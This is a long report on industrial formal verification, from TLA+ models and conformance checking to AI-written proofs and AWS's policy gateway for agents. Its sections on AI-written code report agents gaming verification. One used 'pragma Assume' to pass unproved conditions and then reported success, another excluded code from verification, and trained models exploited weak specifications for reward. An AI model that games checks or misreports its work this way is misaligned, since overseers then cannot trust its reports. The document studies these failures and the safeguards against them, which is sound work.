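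Infer has spread widely. Meta published its code in 2015, and Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Spotify have used it. Dodds and colleagues describe Muse, an online service that ran Infer and similar tools on every change to a customer's code. They found that much of the difficulty was getting the tools to run at all, which Muse did for its customers. CodeRabbit, a code-review product, also runs Infer on changed files. None of this shows how many bugs the users fixed, and Meta had a team of specialists who adjusted Infer to its programmers' needs, which a small company doesn't get with the free tool.

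The opposing conclusion is that finding bugs is different from proving that none remain. Suppose a program has 100 faults and a tool finds 90 of them. If each fault causes crashes equally often, fixing those 90 will reduce crashes by 90%. But if the faults are security holes, an attacker needs only one of the remaining ten. A cloud provider that promises to keep its customers' data apart has to rule out such holes, and it can't do that by fixing bugs, however many it fixes, without showing that none are left. Zoncolan's 43.3% is impressive for a single tool, but it is a share of the bugs that Meta discovered, and the number Meta missed is unknown.

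Each conclusion is right for a different kind of code. Proof is the stronger protection for a small component that attackers are likely to target, provided that engineers can specify it and it seldom changes. Cryptographic code is like this. Dodds and colleagues report that AWS's proofs for it often pass again automatically after a change, which matters because the programmers who change the code usually cannot repair a proof. Most of Meta's code has no such specification, and a proof of it would soon be out of date. A proof also covers only the verified component, and flaws have been found in unverified parts of AWS-LC. Infer can search millions of lines, but only for a few kinds of error.

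AWS also does a good deal of bug-finding, for example with ShardStore's random tests, PObserve's checks of logs and Project C2. Meta's experience is good evidence that another organization can repeat this success in code that changes every day, but almost no evidence about the proofs that AWS uses to keep attackers out.

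## Smaller companies and checking designs instead of code

Intel, Microsoft and Meta all had specialists in formal methods and huge numbers of users, so their experience can't show whether a company with neither would benefit. Smaller companies have mostly adopted one part of AWS's work, checking designs with a model checker. In *A primer on formal verification and TLA+*, Vanlightly (2023) says he uses model checking because it is practical enough to fit into a busy schedule.

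### Two workers and one job

An engineer on a small team typically writes a model of up to a few hundred lines in TLA+, P or a similar language such as Alloy or Quint. Alloy describes systems through relations between objects, and Quint has a syntax closer to that of ordinary programming languages. The engineer states some invariants, runs the model checker on a small instance and studies any sequence of steps that violates them.

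Suppose a company's website stores jobs in a database, such as sending an invoice, and several copies of a program, called workers, look there for something to do. A TLA+ model of one job needs two variables. The variable `job` is "waiting" or "taken", and `state` records whether each worker is "idle", "ready" or "running". Workers can take two kinds of step:

```
Look(w)  == /\ state[w] = "idle"
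            /\ job = "waiting"
            /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![w] = "ready"]
            /\ UNCHANGED job

Start(w) == /\ state[w] = "ready"
            /\ job' = "taken"
            /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![w] = "running"]
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. The `EXCEPT` expression changes only the entry for worker w. An idle worker becomes ready if a job is waiting, and a ready worker takes the job and runs it.

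The customer should get only one invoice, so two workers must never run the job at once. For all workers v and w:

running(v) ∧ running(w) → v = w

With two workers, the model checker finds a violation after four steps:

| Step | Job | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | waiting | idle | idle |
| A looks | waiting | ready | idle |
| B looks | waiting | ready | ready |
| A starts | taken | running | ready |
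| B starts | taken | running | running |

Worker B acts on an outdated check, as the slow enactor did in AWS's October 2025 outage. To fix the design, the engineer adds the line `/\ job = "waiting"` to `Start`, so that a worker repeats the check and takes the job in one step. This reduces the model's reachable states from nine to eight, none of which violates the invariant. The engineer still has to make the same change in the program, for example with a database command that marks the job as taken only if it is still waiting.

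The engineer can then add crashes to the model. If a worker crashes after taking the job, nobody sends the invoice, which violates the liveness property that every job eventually finishes. A common fix is to give the worker a lease that expires, so that another worker can take over. But if worker A is only slow, its lease can expire while it is still running, and when worker B starts, the model checker reports the original violation again. The team then has to decide whether it can make jobs safe to run twice. It is much better to find this problem in a short model than after customers have received duplicate invoices.

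In *Using Formal Methods at Work*, Wayne advises beginners to write several short, partial models instead of one model of the whole system. He once spent a couple of days trying to work out why a switch for stopping jobs had no effect. When he wrote a specification, he saw at once, before running the model checker, that the switch stopped new jobs from joining the queue but let workers continue with those already in it. He describes his writing on formal methods as partly advertising for the workshops he teaches.

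Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) point out in *TLA-Verus* that TLC can handle only small configurations and may therefore miss errors that appear as a system grows.

### MongoDB's two attempts to connect a model to code

Wayne says many programmers see little point in models because they distrust anything that isn't code or forced to match it. Conformance checking, which tests whether a program and its model agree, would answer that objection and limit drift between the two. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) reports that MongoDB, a database company, tried two forms of conformance checking on separate products, and that one attempt failed and the other succeeded.

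Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, explains the two methods in terms of sets. Let S be the set of all sequences of steps that the specification allows, and P the set of all sequences that the program can carry out:

- **Trace-checking** looks for violations of P ⊆ S in recordings of what the program did, as AWS's PObserve does.
- **Test generation** looks for violations of S ⊆ P. Engineers turn sequences from the specification into tests and check that the program can follow them.

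The team tried trace-checking on the MongoDB Server, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. They used an existing 345-line TLA+ model of how servers in a group determine which data a majority of them has copied. Two engineers stopped after ten weeks of work. Only one of the five handwritten tests they had checked produced a recording that matched the model. Davis's 2025 account says none did.

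Recording the server's behaviour took about a month of that time. Each record had to capture several variables at the same moment, but different locks protected them, and acquiring locks in the wrong order can freeze a program.

The model was also much simpler than the server, because engineers had written it to document and check a design. For example, it allowed at most one leader at a time, while real servers can briefly have two. The engineers added or changed 252 lines to bring the model closer to the code. This increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes, but the model still left out details that the recordings contained.

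Trace-checking immediately exposed a real bug. The server counted copies of data on newly added machines towards the majority before those copies were safe. But the team already knew about it, and because the bug appeared four steps into a recording, the other 2,683 steps went unchecked. The engineers gave up when they realized that connecting each further model to the code would take nearly as much work as connecting the first.

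Meanwhile, Hirschhorn tried test generation on Realm Sync, a product with three active developers that kept data consistent between phones and a server. Suppose a list contains 1, 2 and 3. One phone changes the third item to 4, while another removes the second item. The removal moves the third item into second place, so the change has to apply there for both phones to end up with 1 and 4. The rules for 21 such combinations took about 1,000 lines of C++, and MongoDB needed a new version, written in another language, that behaved identically.

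Hirschhorn translated the C++ rules into TLA+ by hand in two weeks. The model checker crashed in an endless loop when one phone swapped two items and another moved one. He found the same bug in the real code, where extensive random testing had missed it. In another two weeks he wrote a program that generated 4,913 tests from the model. These tests covered all 86 branches of the rules, while the 36 handwritten tests covered 21% and about eight million random runs covered 92%.

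Test generation succeeded because the code was a small, self-contained function and the model followed it closely. But a model copied from code can repeat the code's mistakes. The main invariant required only that all copies of the data end up the same, which would hold even if every rule emptied the list. Davis and colleagues therefore checked the model and also tested the C++ code against it.

MongoDB later discontinued Realm Sync but continued to generate tests from models. *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB* (Schultz and Demirbas, 2025) models the boundary between the database's transaction protocol and its storage engine. According to MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026), engineers can generate and run 87,143 tests of that boundary in about 40 minutes. These tests cover every state of a model with two keys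 and two transactions.

Trace-checking can also work on a large existing program, as the team behind Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework showed after months of work. If Davis were starting again, he would record events that are easy to observe, such as messages between servers, and correct each mismatch immediately.

### A message queue at Datadog

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, had a worldwide outage on 8 March 2023. It applied what it learned to Courier, a new service that passes messages between parts of its products. In *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing*, an article on the company's blog, Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim (2024) describe how they checked Courier's design.

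They modelled Courier in TLA+, including restarts and database failures. Their main property was that no message is lost, so every message must eventually be either delivered and deleted or set aside after repeated failures:

◇□ (messages sent = messages deleted + messages set aside)

The diamond means "eventually", so the formula requires the two sides to become equal at some point and stay equal. TLC checked about 5.5 million states without finding a violation. The engineers still found several bugs in their code just by thinking about whether it matched the model.

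The model could not show how much traffic Courier would handle during a partial outage, so the engineers also wrote a simulation. A database with 100 machines stops working if it loses 51, because it needs a majority. Courier instead spreads its data over several smaller databases. With ten databases of ten machines each, losing 51 machines could leave up to eight databases working, or none if every database lost at least five. The engineers simulated favourable and unfavourable patterns of failure, then shut down machines in a test system. The results were close to the simulation's.

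Performance tests later showed that the design needed too many resources to run at the required speed, so the team added a component called a sequencer to order messages for delivery. When the engineers added it to the model, TLC found a sequence of steps in which a message never arrived. The receiver had tried three times and given up before the sequencer ran. In the real system the sequencer runs every three seconds, so the engineers accepted the delay and concluded that their property was too strict. They did not repair the design, but the violation made them state exactly which delays they would accept.

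Parthiban and colleagues find it tedious to keep models up to date once a system is in use. They may update a model for a large design change, but they often rely on ordinary tests for routine features and bug fixes. Datadog therefore accepts some risk that its models will stop matching its systems, to save work.

### A web developer at an education company

eSpark Learning sold an app that chose educational apps for schoolchildren, whereas MongoDB and Datadog sell software to other companies' engineers. In *How I got into formal methods*, Wayne describes how he began using TLA+ as a web developer at eSpark. The savings he reports in his business case came from that project. Before the 2016 school year started, one colleague on his team left and another moved, so for a time he was its only engineer. He came across the AWS paper, taught himself TLA+ and applied it to the problems that arose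 when new schools joined.

Colleagues expected little from TLA+, which looked like an academic hobby, and Wayne admits that only about a quarter of his experiments at the company were useful. But this one found many bugs, and the chief technology officer said he had never seen anything like it in ten years. In a testimonial on Wayne's sales page, eSpark's director of engineering credits TLA+ with helping the company release complex code early without substantive problems.

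This is good evidence that a team can benefit without specialists, a large fleet or a product that other programmers depend on, but weaker evidence that a typical team would. Wayne, who wrote most of the account, had degree-level training in mathematics and was unusually willing to experiment, though he isn't sure how much the training helped.

### Running the real code in a simulated environment

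Some smaller companies avoid the gap between model and code by testing the real program in a simulated environment. In this method, called deterministic simulation testing, engineers replace the clock, network and disks with simulated versions, and a starting number called the seed determines every random event. If a run fails, an engineer can repeat it exactly with the same seed and the same version of the code. AWS also uses this method. Like property-based testing, the method covers only the runs that engineers try.

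TigerBeetle designed its database for financial transactions with this kind of testing in mind. According to the company's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), the database avoids running several threads at once in the code that coordinates its work, and all copies of the data become identical byte for byte. *We put a distributed database in the browser* (2023), also from TigerBeetle, reports that 3.3 seconds of simulation covers 39 minutes of running time, about 700 times as fast. This speedup doesn't measure the variety of faults that the simulator can reveal.

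Running a simulator can be expensive for a small company. TigerBeetle's *November in TigerLand* (2024) reports that the company devoted 1,000 processor cores to its simulator. At a hypothetical price of 3 cents per core per hour, running them all year would cost about $260,000, more than an engineer costs at Ganssle's rate.

These accounts come from the company that sells the database, but an outside tester has checked its work. Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (2025) describes seven crashes and two safety problems that Jepsen found while working with TigerBeetle. In one of the safety problems, queries that combined several conditions could omit results. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) acknowledges that the company had roughly 20 random-testing programs and that the four that ran queries missed this bug. Jepsen caught it by comparing the results with its own model.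 TigerBeetle fixed every problem in the report except one in which requests retry forever.

TigerBeetle had already begun to add other tests. *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) describes the company's test system that deliberately runs the database without controlling every source of randomness.

Adding deterministic simulation to an existing product is much harder. Datadog's engineers wanted it for Courier but had not managed it, partly because Go schedules tasks unpredictably and partly because Courier consists of three separate programs. Antithesis sells a possible solution, a layer beneath the operating system that makes unmodified software behave deterministically. Jepsen's testing tool has supported running inside it since December 2025. A company that builds its own simulator can also check conditions deep inside its product. Antithesis' *Protocol-aware deterministic simulation testing*,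 a summary of a TigerBeetle talk, gives the internal state of storage as an example.

### What these companies have in common

MongoDB, Datadog and TigerBeetle are smaller than AWS but share several of its conditions. Many customers depend on the same code, and mistakes can lose data or interrupt those customers' services. Much of the difficulty is in a few rules for how machines cooperate, which engineers can describe in a short model. In *On Marketing Formal Methods* (Computer Things, 2019), Wayne names cloud infrastructure and technology sold to other businesses as his most likely markets.

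However, none of this work required AWS's scale. At Ganssle's rate, Hirschhorn's four weeks on Realm Sync cost about $15,000 and MongoDB's failed attempt at trace-checking cost about $38,000, either of which a small company could afford to lose.

eSpark suggests that the type of problem matters more than the industry. Its systems had to coordinate schools, app licences and thousands of devices at the busiest time of year. By Wayne's own account, models bring less benefit for reports that staff can easily rerun, code that mainly copies data between services, numerical calculations, prototypes, and tools whose users constantly correct the results. Ordinary businesses write a lot of software like this, so a company may have only one or two designs worth modelling.

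### Failures that nobody publishes

Published cases exaggerate the average benefit because companies have little reason to write about models that found nothing. Lamport keeps a list of favourable industrial experiences with TLA+ on Microsoft Research's website. Wayne also collects successes, but one of them includes evidence, which such accounts usually lack, that customers would have encountered the bug that was found. According to *The Business Case for Formal Methods*, an engineer found a significant problem within three days of modelling existing parts of Elasticsearch, a search engine. Three months after he fixed it, a user reported the same problem in an older version.

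MongoDB's report on trace-checking is valuable because it describes how much effort went into an abandoned project and why it was abandoned. But it was published alongside a success, and a team with only a failure to report might not have published at all. Surveys of practitioners could reach such teams, but the 2018 survey in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* covered professionals who build systems that have to be dependable. To estimate how often design models are worth the effort for web companies, researchers would need to ask a random sample of those companies what they tried, how many weeks they spent and whether they still maintain the models.

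## Code written by AI models

Smaller companies mostly check designs because a full proof of their code would cost more than it is worth. Some researchers expect AI models to remove this obstacle. Their argument is roughly this:

1. For a small fraction of what specialists cost, an AI model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification.
2. A proof checker accepts the result only if the proof is valid, so nobody has to trust the AI model or read the proof.
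3. People can supply the specification.
4. So any organization that can say what it wants can afford verified software.

The second premise gives the argument much of its appeal. A proof that is hard to find can still be checked mechanically, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or an often-wrong AI model wrote it. If the argument holds, an organization needs neither AWS's scale nor its specialists. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this way of working "vericoding" and imagine a future in which people write only specifications. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and gets code that may contain bugs.

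### Single functions

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested AI models on those that passed quality checks:

| Language | Specifications collected | Passed quality checks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

In one task, the AI model has to add two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to be a list of 0s and 1s too, and to satisfy:

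value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

The AI model writes the function and the proof. A script looks for known ways of cheating, and then the verifier checks the file. If either rejects it, the AI model gets the error messages and tries again, with a limit of five total attempts for most tasks.

The success rates don't show which language is easiest for AI models, because the tasks differ. More than half of the Lean tasks, for example, come from a collection that the other two languages lack. Improvement over time may matter more than the rates. On the narrower job of verifying Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

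Most of these tasks involve a single function. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys et al., 2026) uses similar tasks to test a system that combines an SMT solver with proofs in Lean. O'Hearn, who worked on Infer at Meta, is a co-author. The best setup solved 74% of the tasks in one benchmark and 62% in another, with up to 16 attempts per task and up to 32 rounds of corrections per attempt. The system wrote and verified one standard sorting algorithm, heapsort, but made only partial progress on another, quicksort.

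### Whole repositories

Real programs consist of many functions that depend on one another. A proof about one function may rely on facts about several others, so a change in one file can break proofs throughout the program. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 43 such projects, adapted from real software and translated into Lean. Together they contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In one small example, a bank's program must give every new account a balance of zero.

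An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification in it. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects. Ten projects went unsolved by every agent, even when Ye and colleagues supplied working code and required only the proofs. On the hardest projects, the best agent proved none of the specifications.

The agents tended to work on each specification separately, whereas large proofs need shared intermediate results. They also rewrote functions in ways that broke proofs or stopped other parts of the project from compiling. Maintaining a proof means handling such changes repeatedly, so the result is relevant to U, the yearly upkeep in the break-even inequality, as well as to the initial cost.

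Tests on real cryptographic code support the same conclusion. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, includes a benchmark built from an elliptic-curve library that the messaging app Signal uses, and preliminary results on it were weak.

AI agents have done better with proofs about designs. Strelbytska and colleagues took 16,459 pairs of an existing TLA+ specification and a property it should have, and translated them into Verus by two methods. An ordinary translation program produced 5,160 usable problems, and AI agents proved 3,094 of them, or 60%. When AI agents did the translation instead, they produced 12,352 usable problems and proved 492 of a sample of 500. The second success rate is inflated because the sample contained only problems that the agents had already proved in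 the other translation.

Unlike a run of TLC, a proof of this kind covers systems of any size that the specification allows. A small company could therefore get more assurance from a TLA+ model it already has. The proof still doesn't connect the model to the company's code, a step that Strelbytska and colleagues leave for future work.

### Security software at a German company

Benchmarks measure how often AI models succeed, but provide little information about what a finished product costs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote at secunet, a German security company. The agents used SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language with a built-in verifier. The software includes encryption routines, several network protocols and a messaging program that runs without an ordinary operating system.

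A human supervisor chose among the agents' proposals and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The verifier confirmed 49,280 small logical conditions, about a tenth of which belonged to a component that people had written. Three parts of the collection took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. One of them, an encryption method called FrodoKEM, took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable version. That is a 40-fold saving in time, or about 20-fold after counting the time spent reviewing and preparing instructions for the agents.

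Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative, and it concerns a fairly weak guarantee. For FrodoKEM and most of the other components, the proofs show only that the program never makes certain errors while running, such as reading outside a table or exceeding the largest number it can store, not that it encrypts correctly. The rules against these errors are the same for every program, like Infer's rules about memory. The agents did prove that some simpler routines, including AES and the SHA hash functions, compute the right function.

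Even a 40-fold saving would not put every proof within reach. Suppose AI cut both the initial cost and the upkeep by a factor of 40 in the invented example of a firm with a hundred servers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost over five years | $3 million | $75,000 |
| Servers needed to break even, at $3 per server per year | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Yearly gain per server that a firm with 100 servers needs | $6,000 | $150 |

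The firm would still lose money at $3 per server. But a gain of $150 is plausible for servers that handle payments or medical records, so many more organizations would break even, and scale would matter less, though it would still matter.

### The claim that verification pays for itself

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) argues that verification now speeds up development, because a person can't safely direct several fast, unreliable agents without an automatic check on their work. Hickey reports that he directed five long-running AI agents through ordinary consumer subscriptions over five weeks of evenings and weekends, without reading any of the proofs. The agents produced a compiler for a small language, a program that runs several tasks at once, and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture.

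Brooker also argues that formal methods save time, but he means the time saved by catching design mistakes that people would otherwise discover late. Hickey's agents made many mistakes, and the numbering in their log of problems in the mathematical part of the work reached 256 in two weeks. These problems included results quoted beyond their proper scope. No incorrect proof entered the records in that period. This is unsurprising, since the Lean checker decided which proofs were correct, but it means the agents' mistakes could not accumulate in the records.

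The chip's verification is also uneven. In the first design Hickey submitted, 288 of the 902 circuits that store a bit came directly from descriptions checked in Lean. The other 614 came from hardware code the agents wrote. For later stages of the design, he relied on solvers to confirm that one version matched the next.

Hickey is a formal-methods specialist who once built his own proof system, and he does not claim that other people would get the same results. His project shows that one expert can now do work that used to take a team, but it does not show that the proof checker saved time overall. Testing that would require giving similar agents the same job without a checker and counting the hours spent finding and fixing their mistakes. The project also does not show whether a developer without his training could tell a good specification from a bad one.

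### Ways around the checker

A proof checker guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the proof's assumptions. Proof languages let developers add assumptions so they can leave a gap in a long proof and return to it later. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in SPARK, `pragma Assume` makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. An AI agent can use the same features to get a program accepted.

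At secunet, an agent that could not prove some conditions for an encryption method used `pragma Assume` to make the prover accept them without proof, then reported success. The supervisor noticed, and the agents' instructions now forbid this. Later, an agent used a different setting to exclude whole sections of code from verification. Philipp could not ban that setting because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately needs it. People therefore still have to check for misuse.

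The benchmarks have stricter safeguards. Ye and colleagues start with a fresh copy of the project, add only the parts that the agent was allowed to write, and reject proofs that depend on unapproved assumptions. They also look for a trick in which the proof describes one function while the computer runs another. Strelbytska and colleagues use separate user accounts for the agent that writes the proof, the agent that reviews it and the program that accepts it, so that the agent writing the proof can't approve its own work.

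With such precautions, the second premise looks fairly strong. The remaining risk is the trusted base, which can also contain errors, as the Project Everest team found with F*. People seldom run into these errors by accident, but an agent that tries thousands of variations until one passes might.

### A sorting function that loses its input

Specifications are a bigger weakness in the argument. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that every item in the output must be no larger than the items after it:

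for all positions i < j: output[i] ≤ output[j]

This sounds like a definition of sorting, but it omits that the output must contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a checker would rightly accept the proof. The developer could add further requirements one at a time. For each longer specification, there is still a useless program that passes:

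| Requirement added | A program that passes | Its output for 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | (nothing) |
| It is as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it occurs in the input | Repeat the first item | 3, 3, 3 |
| Every item in the input occurs in it | List each different item once in order, then repeat the largest | 1, 3, 3 |

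The last program fails only when the specification also says that each number must occur equally often in both lists:

for every number x: count(x, output) = count(x, input)

Now 1, 1, 3 is the only acceptable answer. But the specification still doesn't limit the running time. A program could try every order of the items until it finds a sorted one, which for 20 items, at a billion orders a second, could take 77 years. Ye and colleagues observed a milder version of this, in which agents replaced algorithms that were hard to verify with simpler ones that met the same specifications. That is a defect only if someone needed the faster algorithm.

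A person writing a sorting function would be unlikely to return an empty list, even if the specification allowed it, but AI models can learn to exploit such gaps in training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes an experiment in which training rewarded AI models whenever Dafny accepted their answers. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from answers that exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem. After the researchers removed tasks with weak or incomplete specifications, a revised form of training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because both the tasks and the training changed, but the first clearly overstated what the AI models had learned.

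Gloeckle and colleagues also found tasks that were too easy because the specification contained an expression that computed the answer. In a task to count the numbers below some limit, for example, an AI model could copy that expression into its program, which made the proof trivial. The program is correct, but a high score on such tasks doesn't show that AI models can write and verify harder programs. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore required programs that work step by step, and used another AI model to enforce this.

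### Who wrote the specifications

People rarely wrote the specifications for these projects from scratch:

| Project | Source of the specifications | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Existing benchmarks, programming puzzles and library manuals, many of them translated by AI models | An AI model compared translations with the originals, and people inspected a random sample |
| Ye and colleagues | Agents translated 13 projects from formal languages and drafted specifications for 30 Python projects | People reviewed every one |
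| Strelbytska and colleagues | Existing TLA+ specifications, translated by a program or by agents | An AI model reviewed the agents' translations |
| Philipp | Agents, mostly working from published standards | A human supervisor |
| Hickey | Agents, working from requirements he had settled in plain language | Hickey, using simplified restatements |

Several of them still contained errors. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy, some because they were poorly translated and others because the people who wrote them had left something out. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

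Philipp gives examples of such errors in a product. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, derives its keys by hashing four pieces of data in a fixed order. An agent swapped two of them. Every proof still passed because no specification covered the order, and the two computers appeared to connect. The mistake showed when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used, independently written implementation. In FrodoKEM, an agent wrote a routine that worked only for the smallest key size, and official test values for the larger sizes exposed the error.

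In both cases, the useful check came from outside the project, as it did at AWS, where the old authorization engine exposed errors in the new one's specification. Philipp warns that an agent writing both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in each. The same is true when it writes both the code and the specification.

Hickey tries to make specifications easier to review. Along with each proof, his agents supply simpler statements and a proof that these follow from the full specification. Some of these statements are ordinary tests turned into theorems. An example for the sorting function is that sorting 3, 1, 1 gives 1, 1, 3. This doesn't follow from a specification that requires only that the output be in order, so the checker would reject any proof of it and the developer would notice the gap. The method works only for cases that somebody thinks to state, but it takes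 much less expertise than reading the full specification.

### Whether cheap proofs run out of things to prove

Dodds, whose article for Galois lists five characteristics of a specifiable system, predicts that if AI made proofs easy to produce in large numbers, people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel. They would then get stuck, he says, because most other systems have no specification to verify against. He adds that even an AI model such as Claude can't tell people what to want from a system.

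Engineers have to decide what a system should do, as well as express it in a formal language, and both can be difficult. Dodds describes asking clients whether a system should allow some behaviour and hearing that they have never thought about that situation. When he explains that allowing it would also mean allowing something else, they don't know whether that is acceptable either. Most engineers can do their jobs without such a complete view of their system. He thinks requiring a rigorous specification at the start of every project would usually not be worth it.

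Hickey accepts that only a person can know what that person wants, but thinks a good procedure can draw it out. He first writes the objective in plain language. Agents then look for contradictions and omissions and interview him about them, and his answers become the requirements before any code is written. This might help Dodds's clients, since an agent can easily raise hundreds of situations they haven't considered. The clients would still have to decide what should happen in each one, and where they disagree, as the makers of PDF readers do, better questions won't produce agreement.

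The Python projects in *Vero* had no formal specifications, yet agents drafted some from the manuals and tests, and people were able to approve them. This suggests AI can extend verification beyond the compilers and microkernels on Dodds's list. But Ye and colleagues chose projects they could translate faithfully at moderate size, so the sample excludes the kind of software Dodds has in mind.

An old program can also serve as the specification for its replacement, as it did for AWS's authorization engine. AI could make this approach affordable for many more owners of old software. But about a third of AWS's effort went into testing and validation, so even if AI had eliminated all the other work, the project would still have taken about a third as much effort. Agents can help with testing too, but someone has to decide which differences between the old and new programs matter.

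The evidence from 2026 only partly fits the forecast. The best agent in *Vero* made no progress on the hardest projects, so agents have not yet made proofs easy enough to verify every compiler and microkernel. But specifications already limit verification. The defects that survived the proofs at secunet were in cryptography and network protocols, which should be among the easiest software to specify because they have detailed public standards.

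Dodds writes that programming is also very hard, but better tools have made it available to hundreds of millions of people, and the same could happen with specifications. He would start with partial specifications that bring an immediate benefit, as a test case does. The secunet proofs that programs avoid certain errors are useful in the same way. If proofs took little effort to produce, similar ones could cover much software whose full behaviour nobody can specify.

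### Amazon's safeguards for AI-assisted changes

Amazon has more experience with proof than almost any other software company, and it encourages its engineers to use AI. Its response to incidents involving AI tools is therefore some evidence of whether proof has begun to replace human review.

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one region. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes without oversight. Amazon blames user error, saying that someone had set up access permissions incorrectly and that this could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. After the outage, it required peer review for access to live systems. It denies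 a report of a second such incident at AWS.

In early March 2026, customers of Amazon's shopping site could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 reported problems. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note that linked a "trend of incidents" partly to changes made with the help of generative AI. According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper reported that the mention of AI was deleted before the meeting the note was written for. The Decoder reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

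Amazon disputes much of this. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the company's statement that it has no such approval rule and that AWS was not involved in the incidents. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the company also began a 90-day programme to make code changes safer.

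Outsiders can't tell whether the approval rule existed as newspapers described it, but both the review that Amazon confirms and the approval rule that it denies depend on people. If Amazon's account of the causes is right, a proof of the code would not have prevented either incident, since one came from a wrong permission and the other from an out-of-date document. Human review is a natural response to such failures, but it limits how much time AI can save because, as Philipp points out, agents write code faster than people can review it.

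### Project C2

On 30 November 2026, AWS announced Project C2, a tool in which an AI agent drafts a specification for a piece of code and checks the code against it. According to CNA's *Amazon's AWS unveils new software bugfinder at annual conference*, a developer supplies a link to the code and a sentence or two about the kind of bug to look for. AWS says that C2 has found around 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, including bugs that language models alone do not find. AWS had tested the tool internally and was opening it to a limited group of customers.

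The count of 800 bugs, an average of about 36 per project, is AWS's own claim. An outsider can't judge it without knowing how many of the bugs the projects' maintainers accepted as real, how serious they were, and how many false alarms came with them. For comparison, maintainers confirmed half of Pulse-X's reports on OpenSSL.

Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI models have to tell real security flaws from code that only looks dangerous. For example, a program may appear to let an attacker reach an internal server when a network rule blocks the attempt. AWS tested 12 models from five companies and found that false alarms were common. The company deliberately made the test hard by leaving out examples that AI models classified easily. It also gave the models only one attempt and no tools, so the results don't show how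 accurate C2 is.

C2 avoids part of the specification problem. If an agent drafts a specification that is too weak and then proves that the code meets it, the developer gets unjustified confidence and may never find out. A bug-finding tool that uses the same specification misses some bugs, but the ones it reports can still be real. If the specification is wrong rather than weak, the tool raises a false alarm, which a developer can examine and reject.

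## Actions taken by AI agents

An AI agent can cause harm even if every program it uses is correct. For example, an airline's agent could cancel the wrong ticket using booking software that has been proved to cancel tickets properly. AWS leaves the language model inside an agent unverified and checks each action against a set of rules before the action takes effect, much as its cloud checks each request for data against the customer's access policies.

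### A gateway between the agent and its tools

An agent acts through tools, which are programs that do things like look up flights or pay refunds. In December 2025 AWS announced a feature called Policy for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents. Amazon gives the example of a rule that blocks refunds of more than $1,000. With that rule in force, a request could go like this:

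1. The language model reads a customer's complaint and decides to refund $1,200.
2. The agent sends a tool call, a structured request such as `refund(customer: 518, amount: 1200)`.
3. A gateway, which runs outside the agent's code, compares the call with the company's rules.
4. Because 1,200 is more than 1,000, the gateway blocks the call, and the refund program never receives it.
5. The agent can then try something else, such as handing the case to a person.

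The comparison takes milliseconds and always gives the same result for the same call and facts. A company could instead write the limit into the model's instructions, but the model might not follow it. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Bice of AWS compares limits checked this way to the rules of chess, which determine how a piece can move regardless of what anyone tells it to do.

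### Rules in Cedar

Customers can describe their rules in ordinary language, and Policy turns them into Cedar, according to S&P Global (2026). In simplified form, the refund rule might look like this in Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 1000 };
```

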